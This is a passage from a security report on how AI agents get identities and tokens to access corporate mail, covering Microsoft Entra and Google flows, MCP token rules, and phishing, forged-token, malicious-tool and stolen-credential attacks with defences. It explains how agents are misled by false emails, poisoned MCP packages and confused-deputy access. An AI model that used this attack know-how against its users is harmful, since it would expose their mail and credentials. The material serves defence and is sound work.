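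1. The audience of Tc must be the blueprint. If the web page sent a token meant for Graph, Entra would reject it with error AADSTS50013.
2. The *azp* claim in T1, which names the application that obtained the token, must match the blueprint.
3. The *sub* claim in T1, which names the token's subject, must lead to the same child agent that is making the request.

The third check stops one agent from using a T1 that the blueprint obtained for another. If all three checks pass, Entra issues the Graph token.

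Vasilevitzky and Elkabas, writing for the security company Semperis, ran this flow and decoded the resulting tokens. In the Graph token, *oid* contained the user's ID, *appid* contained the agent's, and *scp* listed the permissions. Graph can therefore apply the user's own limits and still identify the request as coming from an agent.

They also tested an agent that acted as itself, which needed only T1 to get a Graph token with its own permissions. Someone who stole a T1 for the invoice assistant could not read the clerk's personal mail without also having Tc, but could use any of the assistant's own permissions until T1 expired.

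The on-behalf-of flow can also supply a refresh token for background work, so the agent may keep acting for the clerk after the clerk closes the page. The Graph token shows whom the agent is acting for, but not whether the clerk asked for this particular search.

### Why child agents cannot open a consent screen

Consent normally ends when the provider sends the user's browser back to an address the application has registered, but a child agent has no such address. Microsoft requires all agents to get tokens through program-to-program requests, so they can't start a browser sign-in. If a developer tries to get consent through the child, Entra returns error AADSTS82014.

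An ordinary client application, such as the assistant's web page, signs the user in and obtains Tc. An administrator approves the delegated permissions in advance on the blueprint and marks them as inheritable, so the child agents receive them without a prompt.

This improves security because an attacker's email can't get the child agent to show the clerk a permission screen mid-task. But approving permissions on the blueprint can grant too much access. If the invoice assistant and its purchase-order helper came from one blueprint with an inheritable mail permission, the helper would also receive it. The company should give the helper its own blueprint, or make a permission inheritable only when every agent created from the blueprint needs it.

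### What Google offers

Google Workspace has no single counterpart to Entra Agent ID. For everyday automation, the closest equivalent is in Workspace Studio, which lets employees build automated flows without writing code. Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) describes flows that run with the user's identity but only the privileges they need. For example, a flow that drafts replies would not automatically have access to everything in its owner's Drive.

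Each flow also has its own identifier. By default, colleagues see an action under the flow's name with the owner's name attached, which is less misleading than a message that seems to come from the owner. An administrator can suspend all flows or withdraw one scope from one flow. These protections began in August 2026 with newly created flows, and Google promised to extend them to existing flows later. Because a flow still runs with its owner's identity, it probably suits a personal task better than a shared mailbox that must keep working after any one employee leaves.

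Google Cloud gives more independent identities to agents on its Gemini Enterprise platform. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*, the platform lists these identities in a registry, and a gateway enforces policies on connections between agents and tools. Each agent has an ID in the SPIFFE format, an open standard for identifying software. A Workspace administrator can enter that ID to control the agent's access, but Google's *Manage Gemini Enterprise agents for Workspace users* lists only two settings. A trusted agent can request access to all Workspace data, and a blocked agent can't access any.

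Outside agents usually act with a user's authority under an ordinary Google grant. Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) announced on 24 November that its Workspace MCP servers and a command-line tool for agents had become generally available, with user confirmations, audit logs and administrator controls. Google plans to require agents to use these channels and to get human confirmation before sending mail or changing sharing settings. GameBusiness.jp's *GmailやDriveを操作するAIは「専用の入り口」経由が必須に、Googleがメール送信や共有変更に人の確認を挟む仕組みを一般提供* (2026) says the requirement will start in February 2027. If Google enforces it, this will close part of the gap described earlier, in which a program with a valid token could bypass the MCP server and its confirmation step.

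For the invoice assistant on Gmail, a grant from a dedicated accounts-payable account remains the simplest arrangement. That account belongs to the department, so the assistant keeps its access if the clerk leaves. The grant doesn't record who is responsible for the assistant, so the company has to record that separately.

### Recording a chain of agents

The assistant may pass part of its work to a helper, which then calls a database. That call should carry enough information to identify the clerk, the assistant and the helper. RFC 8693, the OAuth standard for token exchange, has defined a format for this since 2020.

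The helper sends the token server the token it received, which identifies the clerk, along with a second token that proves the helper's own identity. If the server's policy allows the exchange, it returns a new token for the database. The new token can contain an actor claim, written *act*, that names whoever is acting for the clerk. Actor claims can be nested to show earlier steps:

```json
{
  "sub": "clerk",
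  "aud": "purchase-order-database",
  "scope": "orders.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "lookup-helper",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-assistant" }
  }
}
```

The clerk is the subject, the helper is the current actor, and the assistant is the previous actor. Without an actor claim, the token would make it look as though the clerk had contacted the database directly. RFC 8693 calls this impersonation, as opposed to delegation, in which the actor remains visible.

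The nested record is useful mainly for later investigation. The standard requires the database to base access decisions only on the main claims and the current actor, so it can't refuse a request because an untrusted agent appears further back in the chain. The standard also doesn't require permissions to shrink at each step. The token server has to enforce that, for instance by limiting the helper to the *orders.read* scope.

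Delegation can also be more complex than a chain. Surapani and colleagues point out that agents may split a task among several others and merge the results, or delegate to each other as equals. A nested claim records only one line of actors, so if the helper combined requests from two assistants into one database query, the claim could not represent both.

### What MCP requires of tokens

Agents often reach tools through MCP servers run by other companies, so a token may pass through software that the user has never heard of. The MCP authorization rules dated 25 November 2025 require the agent's software to name the server it wants to reach when it requests a token. The server must reject any token that isn't meant for it, and must not forward the tokens it receives to another service.

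Suppose the purchase-order tool runs on an outside MCP server, and the assistant sends it a token that the mail service would also accept. A dishonest server operator could use the token to read the mailbox. If the token's audience is the purchase-order server alone, the mail service will reject it.

An MCP server that needs to read mail must obtain a separate token for the mail service. Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow does this by exchanging a token addressed to the agent for one addressed to Graph.

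MCP requires the client to name the server in a field called *resource*, but Microsoft notes that the current version of Entra ignores this field and works out the audience from the requested scope. A developer who fills in the right *resource* but the wrong scope could therefore get a token for the wrong service, so the MCP server should check the audience of the token it receives.

### Unfinished standards

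The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, is working on several additions. In August 2026, NIST described two of them as emerging. The first, WIMSE, covers the identity of software that works across several systems. The second, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, lets an application use proof of a user's identity from the company's sign-in system to get access to another application, so the company can control the connection centrally. A third specification, Transaction Tokens, would carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents and help ensure that it narrows as they pass it on, which would address the main weakness of nested actor claims.

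NIST itself is still at an early stage. In February, it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposing a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can apply to agents. NIST took comments until 2 April. It received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference session on NIST's next steps. NIST plans to release an online resource hub and further publications.

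Delegation across several agents is among the least settled issues. WorkOS, which sells identity software, says that NIST treats it as an open question and that companies relying on deep chains of agents should "expect to pioneer". A company can avoid much of this uncertainty by keeping its chains short. The invoice assistant needs only one helper, to look up order numbers, and an ordinary program can do that without a language model.

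### The case against a separate identity

Every agent identity adds an account that someone must review and eventually delete. User accounts for agents are the most troublesome, because existing rules may treat them as employees. Many companies use dynamic groups, which add any account that matches a rule. *Microsoft Entra agent users can join your dynamic groups* (2026) describes a test in which a rule for "all member users" also matched an agent's user account. If membership of that group opens the staff handbook and a shared finance folder, the agent can open both, even though nobody decided to give it access. Administrators can add a condition that excludes agents, but they must first find every rule that needs one.

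Short-lived agents can also exhaust a tenant's limit on directory objects, because each agent user counts towards it. Microsoft sets the limit at 50,000 by default, or 300,000 for a tenant with a verified domain. A deleted agent user still counts, at least in part, for about 60 days. A company that created a new agent user for every invoice could reach the limit within months.

A separate identity can also create a confused deputy problem when the agent can see more than the person asking it a question. Suppose a warehouse employee asks the invoice assistant what the company pays a particular law firm. The assistant can read the firm's invoice under its own authority, so it may answer even though the employee can't read the invoice.

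If the assistant used the employee's authority to answer the question, the mail service would refuse the request. In the safest design, the assistant therefore acts as itself when it processes incoming invoices and uses the on-behalf-of flow when an employee asks it for information. The developer has to keep the two modes separate, because an answer drawn from the assistant's notes or memory of earlier invoices would also bypass the employee's access limits. A simpler solution is to let only the accounts-payable staff talk to the assistant.

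Neither arrangement helps much when a false email misleads the agent, because Entra will still have identified the agent correctly. If the agent has its own identity, an administrator can disable it without locking the clerk out of their mail, but only after someone notices the problem.

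## How do attackers gain API access by posing as someone trusted?

An attacker can read a company's mail through the APIs that agents use, without knowing a password or tricking an agent. The attacker may pose as a useful application, a device that the user is signing in to, the provider's own token system, or the supplier of a tool. Each attack passes the existing checks and depends on another check being missing.

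| The attacker poses as | Check that succeeds | Missing check | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| An application | The user signs in and approves access on the provider's real page | Who runs the application | Approval by an administrator |
| The user's own device | The user signs in and enters a code on the provider's real page | Whether the user started that sign-in | Blocking sign-in by device code |
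| The provider's token system | The token looks valid to the service | Whether its issuer may vouch for that account | Repair by the provider, with logs to detect misuse |
| A tool supplier | The tool does what the agent asks | Who published it, and what the latest version changes | A list of approved tools at fixed versions |

### A false application

In consent phishing, an attacker registers an application with a provider such as Microsoft or Google and persuades a user to give it access. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026), a public notice dated 1 September, describes attacks since late 2025 on prominent people, their families and acquaintances. The attackers posed as government officials, journalists and event planners, and sent links that seemed to lead to a shared file or invitation.

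The attacker gives the application a plausible name, such as that of a storage service, and chooses which permissions it will request. The link opens the provider's real sign-in page and permission screen, as in any OAuth connection. If the victim clicks "Allow", the attacker's application can use every permission listed there.

Passwords and multi-factor authentication don't stop consent phishing because they verify the user's identity, and the real user is the one who approves the application. The attacker never has to sign in as the victim because the application receives its own tokens. It keeps using them, just as the invoice assistant keeps working after the clerk goes home. The FBI warns that changing the password doesn't end this access, so the victim has to remove the application in the account's security settings.

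The notice is better evidence of how the attack works than of how often it succeeds. Kapko (2026) notes in *FBI raises alarm over deceptive phishing campaign targeting prominent people* that the FBI did not say how many victims there were or describe the attackers' origins and aims.

Attackers can pose convincingly as AI agents. Suppose a company announces its new invoice assistant, and the next day a clerk receives a message with a link to connect it. The clerk expects a permission screen, because a genuine assistant would ask to read mail and write drafts. A fake one can use the same name and ask for the same scopes, and even an expert can't tell from a list of scopes who runs the server that will receive the mail.

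An administrator who approves a fake application can do far more damage than a clerk who does the same, because the administrator's approval could cover every mailbox in the tenant.

### Deciding which applications staff may connect

A company can turn off user consent, so that an employee who tries to connect an application can only request approval from an administrator. The administrator can contact the vendor, read the contract and compare the requested scopes with the application's purpose, which an employee facing a permission screen has no time to do.

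Microsoft's list of permissions marks delegated mail permissions as not needing an administrator's approval, but a tenant's consent policy can be stricter. In July 2025, Microsoft began moving tenants to a Microsoft-managed policy that stops employees from approving outside applications' access to files and SharePoint sites. Tenants with their own policy keep it, and Microsoft can change what the managed policy covers. A company should therefore check that its tenant requires an administrator's approval for mail permissions too.

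Google Workspace normally lets adult employees approve outside applications themselves unless an administrator changes the setting. Google reviews applications that request Gmail scopes, which gives some protection. But an employee can often click past the warning for an unreviewed application, and one such click is enough to give an attacker access to that employee's mailbox.

#### Verified publishers

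One compromise is to let employees approve applications only from verified publishers, and only for permissions the company considers low-risk. In Microsoft's system, a verified badge means the developer has linked the application to a business account whose identity Microsoft has checked. The badge is evidence of who published the application, but it doesn't show how the publisher handles mail.

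Criminals have also obtained verified-publisher badges. In January 2023, Microsoft disclosed that attackers had posed as real companies when joining its partner programme, then used their verified status for consent phishing. Microsoft's *The Digital Crimes Unit* lists a May 2026 case involving another kind of verification, in which a criminal service called Fox Tempest used "verified" software to deliver ransomware. An app should need an administrator's approval to read or send mail, even when its publisher has a badge.

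#### Allowlists by client ID

An allowlist is stricter because it blocks every application except those the company has chosen. It should identify each application by its client ID, the unique identifier the provider assigns at registration. Anyone can register a second application called "Invoice Assistant", but it will have a different client ID. The administrator should get the ID from the vendor through a known contact, because an attacker could put a false one in the same email as the link.

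In Google Workspace, an administrator can look up an application by its client ID, then trust it, limit it to certain data or block it. In Entra, the administrator approves specific applications and turns off user consent for the rest. That approval normally covers every user in the tenant, so the administrator should also restrict the application to assigned users, such as the accounts-payable staff.

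Turning off user consent in Entra doesn't remove the grants that employees have already made. An administrator has to review those separately, because they may include access for a fake application.

An allowlist also can't control what an approved application does. A vendor can start storing mail in a new place without changing its client ID, and attackers can steal genuine tokens from an approved vendor.

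### A false sign-in

Device-code phishing doesn't require a fake application. It abuses a sign-in method designed for televisions, printers and meeting-room equipment, where typing a password is awkward. The device shows a short code, which the user enters on the provider's website from a phone or computer. The provider then gives the device its tokens.

The attacker starts the sign-in and sends the victim the code, perhaps with a message about a shared document. The victim enters the code on Microsoft's real page and completes any password or multi-factor check. Microsoft then gives the tokens to the attacker's session, because that session requested the code. Microsoft describes this weakness as a trade-off of letting users sign in on a separate device, since the session that requested the code is not strongly tied to the user.

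This method is older than the current wave of AI tools for criminals. In February 2025, Microsoft (2025) described a campaign in which a group it calls Storm-2372 disguised its requests as Teams meeting invitations. A year later, criminals could rent the method as a service.

#### Kali365 and EvilTokens

The FBI's *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* (2026), a notice dated 21 May, describes a subscription service first seen in April and distributed mainly through Telegram. Kali365 gives subscribers AI-written phishing messages, campaign templates, a dashboard for tracking victims and a way to capture tokens. The FBI says this lets less technical attackers carry out such attacks.

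EvilTokens, which launched in February 2026, cost $1,500 to join and $500 a month, according to Greig (2026) in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*. Its phishing emails used 44 themes, including invoices. Once a customer had access to an inbox, a chatbot could also search it for discussions of wire transfers, supplier invoices and the employees who move money, and suggest whom to impersonate.

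Microsoft took EvilTokens offline in September with a US court's authorisation, and police in London arrested two men. Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) credits the company's Digital Crimes Unit and partners with the disruption. According to Greig, the operation seized 50 websites and disabled 150 other domains, and Microsoft linked the service to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations. The inbox count doesn't show how many intrusions led to a fraudulent payment.

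An accounts-payable mailbox is an ideal target for such a service. TechSpot's *Microsoft takes down EvilTokens service* (2026) reports that EvilTokens could analyse up to 5,000 emails at a time and help its users come up with a believable reason to change banking instructions. Much like the invoice assistant, the criminals' chatbot read invoices, worked out who pays whom and drafted messages. TechSpot quotes Microsoft's advice to assume that criminals may understand a stolen inbox "in minutes, not days".

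#### Blocking device codes

The FBI and Microsoft recommend blocking device-code sign-in wherever a company can do without it. In Entra, an administrator does this with a conditional access policy. The FBI advises first checking which devices and processes depend on the method, then blocking it for everyone else. It also advises blocking authentication transfer, which lets a user carry a sign-in from a computer to a phone. If a company can't restrict device-code sign-in completely, the FBI advises excluding emergency accounts from the policy so that administrators don't lock themselves out.

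The exceptions will probably include meeting-room equipment and some command-line tools that developers run on machines without a browser. A developer may ask for an exception to connect an agent this way. The invoice assistant doesn't need one, because its blueprint can authenticate with its own credential.

An allowlist of applications may do little against this attack. In one case Microsoft describes, the attackers used a Microsoft Office application to create rules in a victim's inbox, and few companies would block Office. The 15-minute limit on device codes doesn't help much either, because the newer services request a code only when the victim opens the phishing page.

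Training can help with the sign-ins that a company has to allow. WeLiveSecurity advises users to check which application is requesting access, which account is involved and whether they started the sign-in themselves, which only they can know. But a clerk who handles dozens of invoices a day will sometimes get it wrong, so blocking the sign-in method is more reliable.

Google deliberately limits its device-code method to a short list of scopes. The list doesn't include Gmail's scopes, so an attacker can't use the method to get a token for reading mail.

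### A false token

Consent phishing and device-code phishing both need an employee to approve something. An attacker who can forge tokens needs nobody's approval.

The provider signs each access token with a secret key, and the mail service checks the signature to confirm that the token came from the provider. Anyone who steals the key can forge tokens in other people's names. In 2023, the hacking group Storm-0558, which several investigators have linked to China, used a stolen key to forge tokens for Microsoft's mail service.

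The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the report of a US government inquiry, found that the group broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations. The more than 500 victims included the US commerce secretary. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The group had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but postponed the work. The business mail service also accepted tokens signed with this key because it failed to check whether the key was allowed to sign for business accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the key and this flaw together allowed the group to access essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. When the board published its report, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group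 had obtained the key.

#### The Entra flaw of 2025

*One Token to rule them all* describes a different failure, which security researcher Mollema found in July 2025. Microsoft's own services used "actor tokens" to act for users when contacting each other. An old interface to the Entra directory accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from. With a token from a test tenant, Mollema could act as any user in another tenant, including a global administrator.

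The interface gave access to the directory rather than directly to mail, but an attacker posing as an administrator could have created accounts or given an application new permissions, and then used them to read mailboxes. Microsoft fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-55241) three days after Mollema reported it. Microsoft detected no abuse in its internal records, but customers could not confirm this because their logs did not record data being read through the old interface.

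#### Why permission settings could not help

A service applies a customer's permission settings only after it authenticates the caller. Suppose a company had limited its invoice assistant to one mailbox. An attacker whose forged token named an employee or an administrator would get that person's permissions instead of the assistant's.

Conditional access couldn't have blocked an attack using the Entra flaw either, because actor tokens bypassed those policies. Mollema concluded that tenants could not have protected themselves by changing any setting. Only Microsoft could add the missing checks, which would reject a consumer key used for business mail and a token from the wrong tenant.

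Customers can still improve their chances of noticing such an attack. The State Department discovered the 2023 intrusion, which Microsoft's security staff had missed, through a custom alert on a log that records access to messages. At the time, that log required a premium licence, and the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers include basic security logs at no extra charge. The company should keep this log for the accounts-payable mailbox and have someone review its alerts, since the activity in the State Department's alerts could have passed for normal.

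A company that runs its own MCP server can make the same mistakes on a smaller scale, because the server has to decide which tokens to accept. If the purchase-order server accepts any token with a valid Microsoft signature, someone in an unrelated tenant can obtain one and get in. Besides the audience check that MCP requires, the server should confirm that the token comes from the company's own tenant, has not expired, and names an application or user that may read purchase orders.

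### A false tool

An attacker can also supply the software that connects the agent to the mail service, such as an MCP server. Developers often install these servers from public registries, where almost anyone can publish a package under a familiar-looking name.

In September 2025, someone published the package postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry for JavaScript software. It appeared to come from Postmark, a company that sends email for other businesses. Postmark's *Security Alert* says the company had no involvement with the package and had not published an MCP server on npm. The impostor released 15 versions to build trust, then added code to version 1.0.16 that secretly sent a blind copy of every email to an outside server.

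According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the package first appeared on 15 September and the harmful version followed on 17 September. A developer who saw 15 earlier versions might have thought the project was well established, though it had existed for only two days.

The security company Koi discovered the code, and The Stack reports that the package disappeared from the registry after Koi contacted its developer. Installed copies remained on users' machines, so users had to delete them and replace any credentials the package might have exposed. Paubox reports 1,643 downloads, which is not a count of victims because download figures also include automated systems and repeat installations.

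This attack needed no prompt injection. The agent called the right tool with the right text, and the tool sent the email as requested. The mail service received a genuine credential with permission to send, which also covered the extra recipient. A clerk who approved each message would not have noticed the blind copy, because the tool added it after approval.

If the invoice assistant could only save drafts, the mail service would block an attempt to email copies. But a tool server is an ordinary program, so it may be able to send the same text directly over the internet. The company should run each tool server with its own narrow credential and let it connect only to the services it needs.

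#### Names that are almost right

Attackers are still copying the names of tool servers. OSV's *Malicious code in mcp-server-postgres (npm)* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a June 2026 package that imitated the official MCP server for the Postgres database but left out the publisher's name that prefixes the official package. OSV's *Malicious code in mcp-server-supabase (npm)* (2026) describes the same trick with the server for Supabase, another database service.

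Both packages collected details of the machine, such as its name, and sent them to an outside server. The entries do not describe any theft of mail. The address that the Supabase imitation contacted includes the word "canary", a common name for a security test, so that package may have been an experiment. Even so, the code ran during installation, before any agent had called a tool, so reviewing a package's tools after installing it is too late to stop such code.

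#### Pinning tool servers

Pinning means fixing a tool server to one reviewed version. The company records the version number and a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the package's contents. If anyone changes the package, its hash no longer matches the recorded one and the installation fails.

A company that had pinned postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would have avoided the secret copies, but it would still have given its mail credentials to an impostor's software. Companies therefore need to check a package's publisher before they pin a version. The safest way is to follow a link from the supplier's own documentation, since Postmark's documentation would have shown that it had no official package on npm.

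Pinning works less well for a server that someone else runs, because the operator can change the code at any time. The company can pin the server's address and keep a copy of its tool list, then require a new review when the list changes. Google's additions to its Gmail server would have triggered a review, but a change in the code behind an existing tool would not.

Pinned software also stops receiving security fixes until someone approves an update. A developer can compare each new version of one or two tool servers with the last, but a company with 50 will probably approve updates without reading them. Companies should therefore keep the number of servers small.

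### Staff who go around the approval process

Strict approval rules can push employees toward tools that the company can't see. A clerk who waits three weeks for an answer may forward invoices to a personal account, paste them into a public chatbot or give an agent the mailbox password. Sharing a password, which NIST found to be common, is worse in some ways than a careless approval, because the administrator then has no client ID to block.

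This is a good argument for fast decisions, but a weak one for letting employees approve anything. Pasting an invoice into a chatbot exposes only that invoice, while a fake application with permission to read mail exposes the whole mailbox until someone removes it. The employee also knows they used the chatbot and can describe what happened, but a victim of consent phishing may not know anything is wrong.

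Before turning off user consent, the company can reduce the temptation by having an administrator list the applications that employees have already connected, approve the useful ones and offer a substitute for the rest. Applications that ask only for a user's name and email address can usually go through without review. Requests to read mail, send mail or open files should go to a named person who has a day or two to respond.

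Fewer requests also lead to better decisions. An administrator who receives 100 requests a week may start to approve them as automatically as the clerks did, and an administrator's mistake can expose the whole tenant.

An administrator can approve the invoice assistant once, in advance, and the company can tell the accounts-payable clerks that it will never ask them for a permission or a device code. A clerk who sees a request in the assistant's name will then know to reject and report it.

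## What happens when an AI integration's credentials are stolen?

A thief who copies an integration's credentials can use its access from any computer until the credentials expire or someone revokes them. The mail service usually can't distinguish the thief from the integration, because ordinary access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. The duration of the thief's access depends on which credentials were stolen.

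| Stolen credential | What the thief can do | How long it usually works |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | Call the mail API within the token's scopes | About an hour |
| Refresh token | Obtain new access tokens for one account | Months, or longer with regular use |
| The application's own secret or private key | Sign in as the application wherever it holds application permissions | Until it expires or someone removes it, sometimes after years |

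An integration that runs on a server usually has to present its own secret along with a refresh token. This helps only if the vendor stores the two in different places.

### Drift, August 2025

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and some had connected it to email. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of the data theft that followed.

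From about 8 August until at least 18 August 2025, an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys. Google infers that the attacker's main aim was to collect such credentials.

On 9 August, the attacker also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a "very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. The attacker could access only accounts that someone had connected to Drift. If a customer had used domain-wide delegation instead, the attacker might have been able to read every mailbox in the company.

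Salesloft, which owns Drift, revoked the application's tokens with Salesforce on 20 August and at first indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Google confirmed the email thefts on 28 August, revoked the Drift Email tokens and told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as possibly stolen. A customer who relied on the first notice would have left its mail connection in place for another eight days. After a vendor is breached, it is safer to cut all of that vendor's connections at once and restore them as the facts become clear.

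### Vercel and Context.ai, April 2026

Context.ai offered an AI Office Suite, whose agents could write documents and act in a user's other applications. According to its *Security Update* (2026), the company found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment in March 2026. It hired investigators, informed one customer and closed the environment.

On 19 April, Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, disclosed a breach. Vercel (2026) traces it to Context.ai, which a Vercel employee used. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, got into their Vercel account and then reached internal systems. The attacker decrypted some customers' environment variables, which are settings that often contain passwords and API keys, but did not decrypt variables that customers had marked as sensitive.

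Context.ai concluded only then that the intruder who broke into its systems in March had probably taken users' OAuth tokens too. Shutting down the servers could not revoke any tokens the intruder had already copied.

Outside researchers have added details of mixed reliability. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) first dated the initial compromise to June 2024, then corrected the date to February 2026. The table separates what the two companies confirmed from what they or others inferred.

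| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The attack on Vercel began with a compromise of Context.ai | Vercel confirmed it |
| The attacker took over an employee's Workspace account and read customers' settings | Vercel confirmed it |
| An intruder entered Context.ai's cloud environment in March | Context.ai confirmed it |
| The intruder took OAuth tokens and used one to enter Vercel's Workspace | Context.ai considers it likely |
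| The employee had granted "Allow All" permissions | Context.ai reports it, but Vercel's bulletin does not |
| Malware on a Context.ai employee's computer started the chain | Trend Micro cites outside researchers, and Context.ai's 19 April statement does not mention malware |
| AI made the attacker faster | Vercel's chief executive suspects it |

Neither company has published how the attacker went from having a token to controlling the employee's whole account. A Gmail token doesn't let its holder sign in to Google as the user, but it may let them read password-reset messages and sign-in links for other services, which they could use to get into the user's accounts there.

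### Secrets in public code

Attackers can get an application's secret without breaking into a vendor, because developers sometimes publish it by accident in a settings file or a public code repository. Infosecurity Magazine's *Azure AD Credentials Exposed in Public App Settings File* describes one such file, which contained an application's ID and secret. Anyone who found it could sign in as the application and, if its permissions allowed, read the company's mail.

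Attackers now use AI agents to look for these mistakes. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), published on 5 November, describes attackers who used ARTEX, an agent framework for offensive security work, to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. Other agents then used the compromised applications inside the victims' tenants. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports that from 28 October a single IP address was signing in to tenants with stolen secrets that still worked. In one case the attackers took data from Azure storage and from key vaults, where companies keep further credentials.

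The security company Todyl studied a campaign that used the same address. Jones (2026) reports in *Attacker abuses Microsoft Entra ID to target downstream MSP clients* that the attacker tried the secrets of 45 applications, signed in as at least 33 of them and entered 27 organisations. The attacker obtained 81 files and access to about 2,300 mailbox items. Several victims had leaked nothing themselves but were clients of IT service providers whose secrets the attacker held.

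After a developer deletes an exposed secret from the code, anyone with access to the repository can still find it in earlier versions, and the commit that removed it may draw attention to it, according to CYPFER's *A Quiet Shift in How Access Is Leaked*. The developer therefore has to replace the secret with a new one and invalidate the old one.

A secret that a vendor keeps private can be just as dangerous if it is stolen. In October 2026, someone used the credential behind ConnectWise's cloud backup service to obtain Microsoft 365 tokens in its customers' tenants. IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) reports an early count of 162 tenants by the security company Huntress, and Security Buzz's *One Stolen ConnectWise Credential Reached Nearly 1,000 Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) reports a later count of nearly 1,000. The backup service was not an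 AI tool, but many AI products connect to Microsoft 365 in the same way. Fernando (2026), in *Entra Multi-Tenant App Mistakes Every SaaS Builder and Admin Should Know*, notes that most software vendors use one application and one credential for all their customers.

### Shorter token lives

Entra's access tokens last 60 to 90 minutes by default, and an administrator can set their lifetime from ten minutes to a day. Google's last about an hour. A shorter lifetime does little against a thief who also has the refresh token and can use it to request new access tokens.

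Entra's refresh tokens normally last 90 days, but each use produces a new one, so a thief who keeps renewing may never reach the limit. Google's refresh tokens for a published application generally have no fixed expiry date, though they expire after six months without use. If the invoice assistant acts under its own identity on Microsoft 365, it doesn't need a refresh token because it gets each access token with its blueprint's credential. That credential therefore needs the most protection.

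Automated attackers also need very little time. In one tenant in the ConnectWise case, an application made itself a global administrator and added new secrets to two other applications within about five minutes. Even a token that expired after ten minutes would have remained valid throughout. IntelFusions notes that Huntress has not tied this activity to the same attacker.

### Tokens that work for only one holder

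Token binding makes a copied token useless by itself. The provider links the token to a private key, and the integration must prove with each request that it has that key. OAuth has two standard methods for this.

The first is DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, which RFC 9449 defined in 2023:

1. The integration creates a private key and a matching public key.
2. It signs its request for an access token with the private key and attaches the public key. The provider records a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
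3. For each API call, the integration signs a short new statement containing the type of request, the address it is going to, the time, a unique number and a hash of the access token.
4. The mail service checks that signature and confirms that the key matches the fingerprint in the token.

An attacker who copies the token from a log can't produce the signature. If the attacker also captures a signed statement, they could replay it only to the same address and for a short time, and the service can reject any statement whose number it has already received.

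The second method, mutual TLS, does the check when the connection opens. An ordinary encrypted connection requires a certificate only from the server, but mutual TLS also requires the integration to present one and prove that it has the private key. Under RFC 8705, the provider records the certificate's fingerprint in the token, and the mail service accepts the token only over a connection that uses that certificate. This is harder to run where a company's network equipment decrypts and re-encrypts traffic.

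Both methods fail if the thief takes the private key along with the token. The key therefore belongs in a hardware module or a key service, which signs statements without releasing the key.

#### What the mail providers accept

Binding works only if the mail service checks for it, and both Microsoft Graph and the Gmail API accept ordinary bearer tokens by default. A company should assume that an AI product's mail tokens are unbound unless the vendor can show otherwise.

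Microsoft's token protection ties a person's sign-in to a registered device. Naunheim (2026) recommends it in *Cached Token Theft* to guard against the theft of tokens from employees' computers. It doesn't help with an agent on a vendor's server, which has no registered device. Google's device-bound session credentials protect the cookies in a person's browser, not the tokens that an integration uses to call Gmail.

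An application can sign in to Entra with a certificate instead of a client secret, which developers sometimes confuse with binding. The certificate proves the application's identity when it requests a token, but anyone who obtains that token may still be able to use it. The certificate is still an improvement over a secret because a thief can't renew access without its private key.

A company can get part of the benefit by restricting where its own application may sign in from. WWT, a technology services company, recommends using a conditional access policy to do this for agents. If the invoice assistant always runs from one known address, Entra can block its token requests from anywhere else. But if someone steals an access token that Entra has already issued, it may still work.

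#### What each measure would have changed

| | Smaller grant | Shorter token life | Bound token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Less data lost from each customer | Little difference, since the attacker was reading mail within about a day of the first known activity | Copied tokens useless, unless the keys were stolen too |
| Vercel | Probably a much harder route from Context.ai to the employee's account | Uncertain, because neither company has said when the attacker used the token | Copied token useless, unless Context.ai kept the key beside it |
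| Exposed secrets | Less access in each tenant | No difference, because a working secret obtains new tokens | Little difference under DPoP, because the thief could register a new key |

A smaller grant is the only one of the three that helps in every case, and the only one that a customer can usually impose without the vendor's cooperation. It can also stop an intruder from extending their access. Microsoft (2026) describes an attacker who tried to add a credential to a compromised application to keep access after losing the stolen user accounts, but failed because they lacked the necessary permissions.

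For exposed secrets, the best remedy is to have no secret that a developer could publish. A managed identity achieves this.

### Keeping credentials away from the agent

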